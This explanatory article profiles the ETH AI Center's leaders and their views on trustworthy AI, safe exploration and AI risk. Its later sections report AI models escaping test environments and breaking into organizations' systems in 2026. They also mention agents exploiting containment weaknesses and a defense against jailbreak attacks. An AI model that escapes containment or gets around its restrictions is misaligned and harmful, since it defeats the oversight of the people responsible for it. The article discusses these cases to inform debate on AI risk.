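# The leaders of the ETH AI Center and their views on AI

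## Who has led the center since 2020, and in what roles

The ETH AI Center is the university-wide hub for artificial intelligence (AI) at ETH Zurich, one of Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology. It supports research, teaching and start-ups. When the center opened on 20 October 2020, Andreas Krause, a professor of machine learning, became its chair, and Alexander Ilic, a technology entrepreneur, became its executive director. In 2025 the center also had a co-director, Melanie Gabriel.

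Professors join the center as members and keep their positions and laboratories in the university's 16 departments. ETH Zurich announced the opening in *ETH opens new centre for AI research* (2020) and illustrated the center's purpose with an app that AI researchers and doctors had built together. The app could predict jaundice in newborn babies from four indicators, 48 hours before the first symptoms. The university wanted more collaborations like this. It also planned for the center to help launch AI start-ups and run joint projects with foreign experts, and it set general aims for reliable and fair AI.

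Much of the leaders' work now involves EPFL, the other federal institute of technology, in Lausanne, which has its own AI Center with over 100 professors. Both universities use Alps, a supercomputer at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), which ETH Zurich runs in Lugano. In December 2023, the two universities launched the Swiss AI Initiative, a research program that builds large AI models and publishes them openly. According to the initiative, CSCS gave it more than 10 million GPU hours on Alps, enough to keep a thousand AI training chips busy for over a year. The ETH Domain, the federal group of universities and research institutes to which both schools belong, contributed 20 million Swiss francs.

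The ETH AI Center and the EPFL AI Center coordinate this large-scale research through a partnership, the Swiss National AI Institute (SNAI). The best-known product is the language model Apertus. Anchisi (2026) describes the Apertus team as researchers from EPFL, ETH Zurich and CSCS in *Apertus partners with Proton’s Lumo AI assistant*.

### The chair and the executive director

Krause leads the center academically while still working as a professor, and Ilic manages it full time. When the center advertised for a co-director in 2025, it wanted someone who would "support the Chairman" and work with the executive director to set strategy. The executive director also has staff who report directly to him. According to the center's 2026 advertisement *Academic Programs Lead*, they include the head of a small unit that handles education programs, grants of computing time and partnerships with other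 universities.

Professors choose their own research, and a manager has little power to direct them, so a center that depends on their cooperation benefits from being led by one of their colleagues. But a professor with a laboratory to run has limited time for budgets, hiring and sponsors, so a manager is useful too. Krause chairs a body whose members do not work for him, and his opinions on AI, like Ilic's, are his own unless those members have endorsed them.

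Krause studies how an algorithm should choose what to measure or try next when every trial uses resources. One strand of this research deals with trials that could do damage, such as testing new settings on a physical machine. The algorithm keeps a statistical model that predicts how the machine will respond to untried settings, with a margin of error around each prediction. It tries a setting only if even the worst outcome within that margin meets a safety limit. Each result narrows the margins for similar settings, so more settings qualify as safe. This sense of "safety" is narrower and more technical than the one used in public debates about AI, but Krause was working on the reliability of learning systems well before those debates became prominent.

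Krause's usual biography also lists two roles outside the university. He served on the United Nations' High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts that worked in 2023 and 2024 on how countries should govern the technology together. He also helped found LatticeFlow, a Swiss company that tests AI models for faults.

ETH Zurich announced at the opening that the center would join the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems (ELLIS), a network of machine learning researchers and institutes. ELLIS's version of the announcement, *New centre for AI research opens at ETH Zurich* (2020), identifies Krause only as a professor and chairman of the new center, so it is evidence of the center's tie to ELLIS but not of any office Krause held in the network.

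Ilic came from business but also had academic credentials. According to his speaker profile at Berlin Science Week, a science festival, he earned a master's degree at the Technical University of Munich and a doctorate at ETH Zurich. He then completed a habilitation, the qualification for university teaching in German-speaking countries, at the University of St. Gallen, which is why ETH Zurich puts "PD" (for *Privatdozent*) before his name. His post at the center is a managerial one, not a professorship.

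His company was Dacuda, which worked on computer vision, the part of AI that extracts information from images. Greater Zurich Area's *ETH opens new AI Center*, a notice from the region's business promotion agency, describes Dacuda as a spin-off from ETH Zurich. Magic Leap bought Dacuda in 2017. The American company makes mixed-reality goggles, which overlay computer graphics on the wearer's view of a room. Ilic ran its Swiss business from February 2017 to August 2020, and during that time built up a research center for computer vision and deep learning in Zurich and another for photonics, the technology of generating and steering light, in Lausanne. The University of St. Gallen named him entrepreneur of the year in 2011, and the accounting firm EY did the same in 2012.

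The ETH AI Center opened about two months after Ilic left Magic Leap. Krause said Ilic was chosen for his success as an entrepreneur, his knowledge of the academic world and his network in AI. These qualified him for the part of the job that involves working with companies and founders, which a professor would have found harder.

Sources differ slightly on how Ilic's role began and what to call it. Berlin Science Week calls him a co-founder of the center, but Krause said in 2020 that he was "delighted" Ilic had "agreed to take on this role", which sounds more like Ilic was recruited to a post that others had designed. Both could be true if Ilic helped plan the center before he took the job. The 2020 release also calls him "managing director" under a photograph and "Executive Director" in the text. These are probably two translations of one German title, as there is no sign that he held two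 posts.

### The co-director

The first clear change to this structure came in 2025, when the ETH AI Center (2025) advertised for a co-director on 21 February. The advertisement said that with the recent launch of SNAI and its flagship project on large AI models, "we aim to expand our leadership team". The timing suggests the center was adding a manager because its work had grown, rather than preparing to replace Ilic.

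The job was largely internal. The co-director would oversee core operations, lead a team of more than 20 people, and allocate budgets and shared staff among the center's groups for research, innovation and communications. When several projects needed the same research engineers or project managers, the co-director would settle the conflict. The co-director would also raise money and be the main contact for the ETH Zurich Foundation, which collects donations for the university. Candidates needed a doctorate or equivalent advanced degree and fluent German and English. The contract was temporary, at 80 to 100 percent of full time.

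Some of these duties overlapped with the executive director's, since both directors would work on strategy and represent the center in public. Adding a co-director therefore did not neatly separate public representation from running the office. The 2026 advertisement for an academic programs lead is further evidence of this, since the post involves running programs day to day but reports to Ilic's office.

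Applications for the co-director post closed on 31 March 2025. On 4 April, the ETH AI Center (2025) advertised for an "Associate to the Directors", an assistant who would work directly with the executive director and the co-director. The center was thus already treating the co-director as a regular part of its management, though it may not yet have chosen anybody, since applications had closed only four days earlier.

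Melanie Gabriel held the post later that year. Greater Zurich Area's *Top 100 Women in AI & Data* (2025) and University of Zurich's *Top 100+ Women in AI+Data* (2025) both give her title as "Co-Director & COO" (chief operating officer). Both pages refer to a report that the ETH AI Center published with the Greater Zurich Area for the 2025 Zurich AI Festival, and Gabriel helped select the women in it. The pages are therefore not independent of each other, but the title they share comes from close to the center. Neither gives the date of her appointment. The COO title fits the job that the center had advertised in February.

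On 20 May, the ETH AI Center (2026) again advertised for an associate to the executive director and co-director, in nearly the same words as the year before. The associate would now also organize the governance meetings of SNAI with "EPFL counterparts", so the directors' office was by then doing regular administrative work for the partnership with Lausanne.

The evidence for who holds each post in late 2026 is indirect. The May advertisement mentions the directors by post but does not name them. The Swiss AI Initiative's 2026 page lists Krause and Ilic under the ETH AI Center, without their titles there, and does not list Gabriel. This evidence is consistent with Krause, Ilic and Gabriel still leading the center, as they did in 2025, but does not confirm it.

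Detlef Günther, then ETH Zurich's vice president for research, spoke for the university when the center opened. Annette Oxenius had taken over that office by the time SNAI formed an alliance with Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (Stanford HAI), which quotes her in its announcement. The vice president's statements represent the university's management rather than the center's leaders.

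### Members and how the center counts them

ETH Zurich set up three kinds of membership in 2020. Core members were professors who specialized in fundamental AI topics, such as machine learning, perception and understanding human language. Associate members could come from any ETH department, other institutions or private companies, and would take part in joint research. Fellows were young researchers whom the center recruited from around the world and supported with scholarships, and core members supervised them.

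The center has more direct influence over its fellows than over any other group, because it selects them and arranges their funding. By 2025 the Dieter Schwarz Foundation, a German charity, was supporting the fellowship, according to the ETH Zurich Foundation's *Uplift*, which profiled two fellows who work on AI for scientific discovery, Paola Malsot and Riccardo De Santi.

The number of professors looks as if it has quadrupled since the opening:

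| Date | Professors | Who is in the count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | About 29 | Core members only, from seven departments | ETH Zurich |
| February 2025 | Over 120 | Professors from all 16 departments | ETH AI Center |
| May 2026 | Over 120 | Professors from all 16 departments | ETH AI Center |

At least part of that apparent growth comes from a change in who is counted. The 2020 number excludes associate members, whom the later totals appear to include, so ETH Zurich did not necessarily quadruple its AI faculty in a little over four years. The published totals from February 2025 and May 2026 are the same, and they are comparable because both include professors from all 16 departments.

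The ETH AI Center has over 120 affiliated professors, while the Swiss AI Initiative counts 70 "AI-focused professors" among its researchers, from more than ten academic institutions. The two bodies may use different criteria, and some AI professors in Switzerland may not belong to the initiative. Still, the comparison suggests that many of the center's professors use AI in another field or study its effects, and do not develop AI methods. A chemist who uses machine learning to search for catalysts and a specialist in language models can both belong to the center, and there is no reason to expect them to agree about the risks of AI.

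The center also advertises "over 1500" doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, or about 12 per professor. That is roughly the size of a research group, so the figure probably includes everyone at that level in the affiliated laboratories. The center's own staff is much smaller. The co-director's team had a little over 20 people in 2025.

### Votes in the Swiss AI Initiative

Some professors also sit on the steering committee of the Swiss AI Initiative. The committee sets the initiative's strategic direction, shapes its areas of activity and decides who gets money and computing time. In 2026 the initiative ran a funding round for research on large AI models and their applications, with full proposals due on 31 March and projects starting in July.

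In the initiative's early period, Krause sat on the steering committee for ETH Zurich and Martin Jaggi, who also works on machine learning, sat for EPFL. Both are still members of the committee, which has since grown. The 2026 version of the Swiss AI Initiative's *Organization* lists three voting members from each school: Krause, Ana Klimovic and Siddhartha Mishra for ETH Zurich, and Jaggi, Pascal Frossard and Antoine Bosselut for EPFL. Joost VandeVondele of CSCS, which operates the supercomputer, attends as an observer and has no vote on how the committee distributes resources.

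The larger committee brings in different expertise. Klimovic works on computer systems, including software for training a model across many machines. Mishra is an applied mathematician who uses machine learning to simulate physical processes such as air and water flow. Krause therefore no longer has to represent all of ETH Zurich's interests in the initiative by himself, but he also has less control over its direction than he would on a smaller committee.

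Ilic has no vote. He sits on a separate executive committee with Martin Rajman, so the national initiative separates professors from managers, as ETH Zurich did in its own center. The initiative's page places Rajman at the ETH AI Center, but this is probably a mistake, since he has long worked at EPFL and one manager from each school would match the equal division of votes. The page also mislabels both men as "Steering Committee" under the heading for the executive committee.

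Klimovic votes for ETH Zurich on the use of the initiative's resources, but that does not give her a post at the center or make her its spokesperson. ETH Zurich has chosen her for a public conversation on 10 December 2026 with Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, about AI safety, the economics of advanced models and the role universities should have in developing them. ETH Zurich's *Global Lecture Series* (2026) introduces her as an associate professor of computer science.

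## What the leaders mean by trustworthy AI

The leaders of the ETH AI Center use "trustworthy AI" to mean AI that is reliable, robust, explainable and fair, and that protects private data. Ilic and Krause adopted the term before the center opened, writing in their invitation of 9 October 2020 that the center would "lead the way towards trustworthy, accessible, and inclusive AI systems" (published by the Zurich Hub for Ethics and Technology; ZHET, 2020).

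ETH Zurich was more specific when it announced the opening eleven days later. It wanted AI models to work reliably and to give results that are "robust, explainable and fair". It also wanted interdisciplinary research, training for fellows and an incubator for start-ups.

Krause wanted AI researchers to develop new methods together with the people who would use them, as well as apply existing ones. *Healthy newborns thanks to artifical intelligence*, from the ETH Board's 2020 annual report, gives the example of designing neural networks for problems in chemistry. Ilic explained the incubator in *Swiss research excellence for trustworthy AI*, an interview with SwissCore, Switzerland's research liaison office in Brussels. He said that Switzerland ranked high in innovation but had produced few large technology companies, and that many AI students had job offers before they graduated. He wanted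 them to consider founding a company while they were still studying.

The first of these aims is clearly connected to trustworthiness, since a doctor may notice a dangerous error that a programmer would miss. The incubator's connection is weaker, because start-ups bring research into use but can sell unreliable products as easily as reliable ones.

### The ethical and commercial reasons

Krause gave two reasons for this research in the 2020 announcement. The ethical reason was that reliability and interpretability relate to "highly relevant questions about the social impact and ethics of AI". The commercial reason was that reliable AI helps the public accept the technology in fields such as health, transport and energy, and that "widespread acceptance is a key competitive advantage".

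The ethical and commercial reasons usually favor the same work, because a hospital will not keep using an app that often misses sick babies. They can conflict when the people harmed have little influence on whether a product succeeds. Suppose the university's jaundice app worked well for most newborns but missed more cases in a small minority. Ethically, the developers would have to fix this even if it was expensive and no hospital had complained, but commercially they would need to only if the errors threatened sales or their reputation. Publishing the error rates could also help doctors while making parents less willing to accept the app.

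Krause seems to think that ethics matters for reasons beyond helping AI sell. In the ETH Board's 2021 interview *Trustworthy AI requires interdisciplinary collaboration*, he called high ethical standards "mandatory" for algorithms that could affect people. He also argued that Europe could shape AI according to its values only if it became a technological leader. Ilic had similarly told SwissCore in 2020 that Switzerland and Europe could either help shape AI "according to our values" or put up with whatever happened.

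In this argument, competitiveness is a way to protect European values. That is plausible, since the people who build a system make many decisions that its buyers never see. But Europe can also influence AI by regulating what it imports. And a developer under pressure to stay ahead has a reason to shorten safety tests, which would weaken the values that competitiveness was meant to protect.

### What each property means

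In the 2021 interview, Krause said that one can judge whether AI is trustworthy only for a specific application. A bad film recommendation does little harm, but a mistake by a medical system or a self-driving car can injure someone, so these systems must be much more reliable. He therefore did not offer general definitions. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), which the US standards agency NIST is now revising, does give general definitions. The table applies them to the jaundice app.

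| Property | NIST's definition | Question about the app |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Performing as required "without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions" | Does it keep giving correct predictions in the hospitals that supplied its data? |
| Robustness | The ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances" | Does it still work in a hospital with different equipment? |
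| Transparency | How much information about the system and its outputs is available to the people who deal with it | Can parents find out which data the developers used? |
| Explainability | A representation of the mechanisms by which the system operates | How does the model turn four indicators into a prediction? |
| Interpretability | The meaning of an output, given the system's purpose | Why did this baby get a high score? |
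| Privacy | Norms and practices that protect people's autonomy, identity and dignity | Could an outsider learn a baby's medical history? |
| Fairness | Equality and equity, including the control of harmful bias and discrimination | Does it serve babies from all backgrounds equally well? |

Krause's example of poor robustness was a sticker on a road sign that would not confuse a human driver but can make an image recognition system misread the sign. His idea of "explainable" is closer to what NIST calls interpretability. He did not think people must know exactly how a model reached a decision, since humans can explain their decisions without knowing what their neurons did. He thought it would be more useful to find out whether the model had based its decision on the sign or on something irrelevant in the background.

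Fairness is the hardest of these properties to define exactly. Suppose the app detects 90 percent of sick babies and wrongly flags 10 percent of healthy ones, in two groups of 1,000. In the first group 100 babies are sick, so the app gives 90 correct warnings and 90 false ones. In the second group 200 are sick, so it gives 180 correct warnings and 80 false ones. The error rates are identical, but a warning is right 50 percent of the time in the first group and 69 percent in the second. When a disease is more common in one group, a test that gives some false warnings cannot have both the same error rates and the same share of correct warnings in each group. Someone has to decide which kind of equality matters more. Krause made the general point that a computer scientist cannot decide alone what a fair system is.

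Alessandro Curioni, the head of IBM Research in Zurich, listed fairness, transparency, explainability and privacy as the "four pillars" of trustworthy AI in the ETH Foundation's *Researchers looking into AI* (2021). Curioni was an outside partner, so his list is not the center's official definition. It shares fairness and explainability with the university's 2020 list and adds transparency and privacy. Krause also named transparency and privacy in his 2021 interview, and called privacy an important European value. Curioni did not make reliability a pillar, though he wanted AI to withstand deliberate attacks.

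### How the properties conflict

A developer cannot always improve all these properties at once. Publishing the medical records behind the jaundice app would let outsiders check which groups of babies the data covered, but would also expose the patients. Removing rare details from the records would better protect the patients, but the model might learn less about unusual cases. NIST warns that when data is scarce, methods that protect privacy can make a system less accurate and so affect its fairness.

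The conflict between privacy and transparency became more important in December 2023, when the Swiss AI Initiative set out to build large language models, which learn to write from huge amounts of text. In EPFL's *Joint initiative for trustworthy AI*, Jan Hesthaven, then EPFL's provost, said everyone must be able to understand how the models were trained and "the sort of data used". ETH Zurich and EPFL also listed data privacy there among the questions they still had to study.

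*Apertus* (2025), the technical report on the language model of the same name, describes a partial solution. The developers published scripts that help others reproduce the training data, and they took steps to prevent the model from memorizing it. Less memorization makes the model less likely to repeat private details to a user, but anyone who rebuilds the data can still read whatever personal information is left in it.

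The aims of 2020 remained after the work on language models began. The ETH Foundation's *Artificial intelligence*, a fundraising page from after the initiative's launch, still sought donations for fellowships and described the center as an incubator. It also still gave a commercial reason, faster economic growth. ETH Zurich's *ETH AI Center Post-Doc Fellowships 2026* (2025) repeats the center's slogan, "trustworthy, accessible, and inclusive AI systems", and every fellow has two supervisors from different fields with equal weight.

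"Accessible" and "inclusive" describe who can use AI and whom it serves, and a system could be both and still make serious mistakes. Krause's standard from 2021 is also harder to apply to language models because they have no single application. One person may ask a model for a poem and the next for medical advice.

### A mathematical version of reliability

Krause's own research includes a much more exact kind of reliability. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, introduced SafeOpt, the best-known algorithm from Krause's work on trials that could do damage. Krause was one of the four authors. The method is a form of Bayesian optimization, the general name for this kind of model-guided search, and works as follows:

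1. The user sets a safety threshold, h, and supplies at least one setting whose performance is already known to be above it.
2. The algorithm tests a safe setting and updates its model, a Gaussian process. For every setting x, the model gives a predicted performance and a margin of error. The prediction minus the margin is the lower confidence bound, l(x).
3. The algorithm certifies a new setting x' as safe if l(x) − L·d(x, x') ≥ h for some setting x that it has already certified. Here d is the distance between the two settings, and L, the Lipschitz constant, is the most that performance can change per unit of distance.
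4. Among the certified settings, the algorithm considers those that could be the best and those that could help certify more settings. It tests the one it is least certain about and repeats the process.

For example, let l(x) = 1, L = 2 and h = 0. The condition is then 1 − 2d ≥ 0, so the algorithm certifies every setting within a distance of 0.5. If x is 3 on some dial, it can try anything from 2.5 to 3.5. Suppose it tests 3.4 and the lower bound there is 0.8. The algorithm then certifies everything within 0.4 of 3.4, which extends the safe range to 3.8.

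If L is wrong in this example and performance could really change by 4 per unit, then at a setting the algorithm had certified, a distance of 0.5 away, performance could fall to −1, well below the threshold.

Sui and colleagues proved that, with a probability the user chooses in advance, the algorithm tests only safe settings and eventually finds one close to the best it can safely reach. It may miss a better setting on the far side of an unsafe region. The proof assumes that the starting point is safe, L is correct, the measurement noise is limited and the user knows an upper bound on the complexity of the performance function. They also tried SafeOpt on recorded film ratings and on data from electrical stimulation of rats with spinal cord injuries. SafeOpt rarely chose an option below the threshold, while a standard algorithm without safety limits chose one fairly quickly.

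In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015), Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause applied a modified version of the SafeOpt algorithm to a real four-rotor drone. The algorithm tuned two numbers that controlled how the drone moved to a new position one meter away. It started from a stable but poor controller and tried no unsafe settings in 30 experiments. A standard Bayesian method would have begun with settings that made the drone unstable.

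This was a practical success, but it did not test the 2015 guarantee. Berkenkamp and colleagues removed L from the algorithm and certified a setting directly if its own lower bound was above the threshold. They also set the margin of error at two standard deviations, a common rule of thumb, instead of using the formula from the proof. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue that such shortcuts lose the guarantee, and their simulations show that the shortcuts can cause unsafe trials. Using the correct formula does not fully solve the problem, because it requires a bound on complexity that engineers currently cannot derive from what they know about a machine. The review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) is more favorable to the shortcuts, saying that they often invalidate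 the guarantees but can still produce usefully cautious behavior.

Krause's group has since extended this research from choosing a few settings to learning long sequences of actions. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm that starts with a cautious way of acting, learned from a simulator or old data. Before each action, SOOPER adds the safety costs so far to a pessimistic estimate of the costs still to come if it takes that action and then acts cautiously. It takes the action if the total is below a fixed budget and otherwise switches to the cautious behavior. For instance, with a budget of 10 and costs of 6 so far, it would continue if the estimate was 3 and switch if it was 5. The ETH AI Center partly funded the work.

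The researchers tested SOOPER on a small remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tires. Over five repetitions, the car learned to perform about twice as well as the cautious driver and stayed within its safety limit throughout. The guarantee covers the expected total penalty for unsafe behavior, so the car may still hit a tire. It also requires a safe starting behavior and accurate estimates of uncertainty. In the practical version, neural networks make those estimates, and experiments, rather than the proof, support their accuracy.

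### Why the guarantee does not cover language models

SafeOpt's guarantee does not apply directly to a general language model. An engineer can measure the distance between two controller settings and may be able to estimate how quickly performance changes between them. Nobody has a comparable limit on the rate of change for written requests, where adding "not" can reverse the meaning. The safety of an answer is also hard to express as one number, because it depends on who is asking and why. SafeOpt also chooses its own trials, while a chatbot must respond to whatever users type, including requests designed to elicit unsafe answers.

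Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, kept the idea of a safe region but learned its boundaries from examples. They took texts labeled safe or unsafe and recorded a language model's internal numbers as it processed each one. An algorithm then found boundaries that separate the two groups. If the numbers cross a boundary while the model generates text, the method moves them back to the safe side before the next word.

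In tests on three language models, this made attacks less successful while preserving the models' scores on a general knowledge exam. But the boundaries depend on the labeled examples, which may not resemble new attacks. The researchers measured how often the defense worked on the attacks they tried, and they have not proved a limit on how often it will fail on others.

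## What they have said about AI risk

Krause and Ilic discussed AI risk at length in *A development freeze would jeopardise transparency*, a 2023 interview with the university's news service, ETH News. Both wanted more reliable models, and Krause called AI-generated misinformation a "real risk". But he dismissed the idea of machines taking over the world as "science fiction".

These remarks concern different kinds of risk. AI already causes harm when it makes mistakes, treats groups unfairly or leaks private data, even if everyone using it means well. Misuse means deliberately using AI to hurt others, for example through fraud or propaganda. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence by 96 experts, uses "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it.

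The interviewer asked about *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published in March 2023. Its signatories, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers, called on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They wanted the public to be able to verify the pause, and they wanted governments to impose one if the labs would not agree, according to InformationWeek's *Citing Risks to Humanity, AI and Tech Leaders Demand Pause*.

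Krause and Ilic answered different questions, so their views are easier to compare side by side:

| Subject | Kind of risk | Krause | Ilic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed models | Present harm | Outsiders need to know the training data to understand bias and flaws | There are "big question marks" about reliability and interpretability |
| Neglected languages and cultures | Present harm | No comment | Large companies will focus on the biggest markets |
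| Misinformation | Misuse | A "real risk" as generated text and images become more realistic | No comment |
| Machines taking over | Loss of control | "Science fiction" that gets in the way of discussing actual risks | No comment |
| Jobs | Economic change | Work will change permanently, and new jobs are harder to imagine than lost ones | People who can work with AI will replace others more often than AI will replace whole jobs |

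Only Krause made the "science fiction" remark, and he was answering a question about jobs, not a detailed argument about how AI might escape human control. When the center was new, Ilic said in swissinfo.ch's *Artificial intelligence won't replace humans* that he wanted AI to help people, not replace them. His answer about jobs is consistent with that.

### The argument against a pause

Krause and Ilic both opposed the pause. Krause gave most of the reasons:

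1. AI developers have huge commercial and strategic interests, so a pause would be hard to enforce.
2. It is difficult to say exactly what to restrict without distorting competition and holding back useful applications.
3. Nobody could stop developers from training models secretly.
4. Secret training would make AI less transparent, and outsiders could no longer examine the data behind a model for bias and flaws.

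Ilic added that language models were still unreliable and poorly understood, and that researchers therefore needed to study them more.

Other academics also doubted that anyone could enforce a pause. In an interview with the Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2023), the technology law scholar Urs Gasser said it would be impossible to enforce one worldwide and put the necessary regulations in place within six months. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* described a legal obstacle in the United States, where companies would challenge a government moratorium in court and could argue that the constitutional right to free speech covers training a model on lawfully obtained data. That objection would not apply to a voluntary agreement between companies.

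Companies with strong commercial interests can still reach an agreement. If two companies would both rather pause together than race, but neither wants to pause alone, each will pause if it can be sure the other has. If each would rather race when the other pauses, they also need a penalty for cheating.

Anthropic's position in 2026 resembled the case in which companies mainly need assurance. The South Tyrolean news site stol.it reported in *OpenAI-Rivale Anthropic schlägt Pause im KI-Wettlauf vor* that the company proposed a coordinated pause but rejected a one-sided one, which it thought would only change who was ahead. Anthropic's research institute wanted to work with others on a system for checking that no participant was secretly gaining an advantage. Yet Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said in January that competition with China made it very hard to slow down because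 an enforceable agreement was hardly possible, which was also Krause's concern in 2023.

In September 2026, Amodei called for better controls and slower development across the industry, and the heads of other AI companies agreed. The commercial resistance that Krause expected had therefore weakened, at least in public, though chief executives can endorse a slowdown without accepting inspections or penalties. Germany's Science Media Center collected reactions from nine researchers in *Verlangsamte KI-Forschung nötig?* (Hagendorff, Hennig and colleagues, 2026) and reported support for regulation and evaluation.

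### Whether inspectors could detect secret training

Supporters of a pause can partly answer Krause's point about secret training by proposing that inspectors monitor computer chips. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed that governments track who owns specialized AI chips. The chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. Inspectors could later examine some of the chips and ask the owner for records of a training run that would produce those snapshots. If the records did not match, or showed a run above the agreed limit, the inspectors would have evidence of a violation.

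This could work for the largest models because they need so much hardware. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations. Assume that a modern AI chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations per second. With 10,000 chips, roughly the number in ETH Zurich's Alps supercomputer, the training would take:

2 × 10²⁵ / (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 5,000,000 seconds, or about 58 days.

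With 100 chips it would take about 16 years. A company might hide 100 chips in an ordinary office building, but 10,000 chips need a data center and around 10 megawatts of electricity.

Better training methods would make cheating easier. If a new method needed only a tenth of the calculations, 1,000 chips could do the same work in 58 days. Governments would then have to lower the limit and monitor more computers. They would also need access to data centers in rival countries, and getting it is a political problem that better chips cannot solve. Krause went too far in saying that nobody could prevent secret training, since monitoring could make it very difficult for the largest models. But no such system was in place in 2023, and Anthropic was still proposing to develop one in 2026.

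A limit on calculations also partly helps with Krause's objection that it is hard to define what to restrict, because developers can count calculations, while "more powerful than GPT-4" is vague. The European Union's AI Act uses such a count to decide which developers have extra duties. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. But the count is a crude measure of danger. A strict limit could stop a large, harmless scientific model and allow a smaller one that is good at hacking, so Krause's concern about useful applications remains reasonable.

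### Transparency and research during a pause

Whether a pause would have made AI less transparent depends on how transparent it would have been without one. Krause saw signs in 2023 that developers were already becoming more secretive. The *International AI Safety Report* later found that companies were sharing less about their training data because they were unsure whether copyright law allowed them to use it, a reason unrelated to a pause.

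Krause's argument is strongest against a ban without inspections, because developers who wanted to break the ban would have a new reason to hide their work. The letter called for a pause that outsiders could verify. If such verification had been possible, inspectors might have learned more about the leading models, although companies might have insisted on keeping the details from the public.

Ilic's argument for more research is also compatible with many of the letter's proposals. Its supporters wanted labs to use the pause to make existing systems more accurate, interpretable and trustworthy. Holger Hoos, a German AI professor who signed it, said in the Humboldt Foundation's *Europe must invest in AI* that the aim was to understand the weaknesses of current systems and work out which regulations were needed. Ilic and Hoos both thought that people did not understand the models well enough,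 but Ilic concluded that research should continue, while Hoos concluded that training more powerful models should wait until research had caught up.

The letter also proposed an independent body to develop safety rules during the pause. Ilic agreed that testing and certification were important, but wanted them to focus on specific applications. He did not want researchers to spend all their time checking existing models when they could also train new ones openly.

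The pause would have left universities considerable room to do this, because it covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4. Even Apertus, which ETH Zurich and its partners released in 2025, took about a third of the computation that Epoch AI estimates was used to train GPT-4. A longer pause could eventually have restricted public research too, but in 2023 the proposed pause would mainly have affected a few large companies.

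### The remedies they proposed

Krause wanted basic research on safer AI and interdisciplinary projects to show how the technology could benefit people. He mentioned research on recognizing AI-generated text and images as a response to misinformation, but said the risk remained.

Ilic's proposals dealt mostly with bias. He suggested that researchers could build open data sets for more languages and cultures, and could consider the cultural backgrounds of the people who rate a model's answers to help train it. If nearly all the raters come from one country, the model may learn that country's idea of a polite or sensible answer. Ilic thought nobody could force companies to do this work, but public research could make it easier for them. He also wanted support for workers and businesses as AI changed their jobs.

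These measures could reduce errors and bias, but they would do less about loss of control. A certificate might show that a medical app makes accurate predictions for its intended patients. It is a different task to test whether a general-purpose AI agent, which can plan and act on its own, would try to get around its restrictions. The agent might behave well in most ordinary uses and still exploit a weakness in the computer system meant to contain it.

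### "Science fiction" and the evidence since 2023

In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* described a broad consensus that AI at the time was not capable enough to cause a loss of control. Experts disagreed about how likely this was over the next several years. Some found it implausible, some thought it likely, and others considered it a modest risk that deserved attention because the consequences could be severe.

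A year later, Amodei wrote that the world was much closer to "real danger" than in 2023, according to The Irish Times' *'Humanity needs to wake up' to AI dangers, says Anthropic chief* (2026). He runs a company that builds AI, so he has unusual access to evidence but also a commercial interest in how people see the technology.

Stronger evidence came that summer, when AI models escaped from test environments and broke into the systems of several organizations. More than 100 companies then called for a global effort to strengthen cyber defenses, as Crellin (2026) reported in *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats*.

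In October, David Basin, a computer scientist at ETH Zurich, was one of 420 scientists who signed *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026). He signed as an individual, and the letter does not mention the ETH AI Center. It says the incidents could be seen as evidence for the importance of alignment, which means getting AI to act as its developers and users intend, but could also be seen as the result of careless security, which stronger barriers would have prevented. The letter calls for work on both alignment and security, and recommends that developers initially keep models with hacking abilities off the internet. It also calls for an international body to record failures and eventually publish them.

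Breaking into computer systems is far less than taking over the world, so the incidents do not show that a catastrophe is likely. But the models acted outside limits that people had set, and a wider loss of control would require some ability to do that. Krause was right that people should distinguish between risks, but his phrase "science fiction" is harder to defend in 2026, because researchers can now study actual cases of AI systems escaping containment.

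Krause may have changed his mind since 2023. A brief search in English and German found no statements from 2025 or 2026 in which he or Ilic discussed superintelligence, extinction or AI regulation. The search could easily have missed a talk or a podcast, and even if they have said nothing, that would not show what they think.

Neither Krause nor Ilic is confirmed to have signed either of two public statements on AI risk. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. None of the first 50 signatories listed is from ETH Zurich, but many others signed. Bengio and Russell signed the second statement, a 2025 statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that could outthink people at nearly every mental task. According to The Decoder, Russell described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures, not a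 moratorium in the usual sense.

The "Swiss AI professor" in the headline of Bolzern (2026), *Schweizer KI-Professor zerpflückt die Weltuntergangs-Panik*, is Marcel Salathé, who co-directs the EPFL AI Center, not the ETH AI Center. Salathé considers warnings of human extinction exaggerated, as *KI-Experte hält Warnungen vor Auslöschung für Spekulation* (2026) also reports. He works closely with ETH Zurich's researchers through the Swiss AI Initiative, but he does not speak for Krause or Ilic.

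### Krause's work on international reports

Krause has advised two international groups that took a broad view of AI risk. The United Nations advisory body on which he served published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. It made seven recommendations:

- an international scientific panel to assess AI's abilities and risks
- regular talks between governments about AI policy
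- an exchange for developing and comparing technical standards
- a network to help countries build expertise
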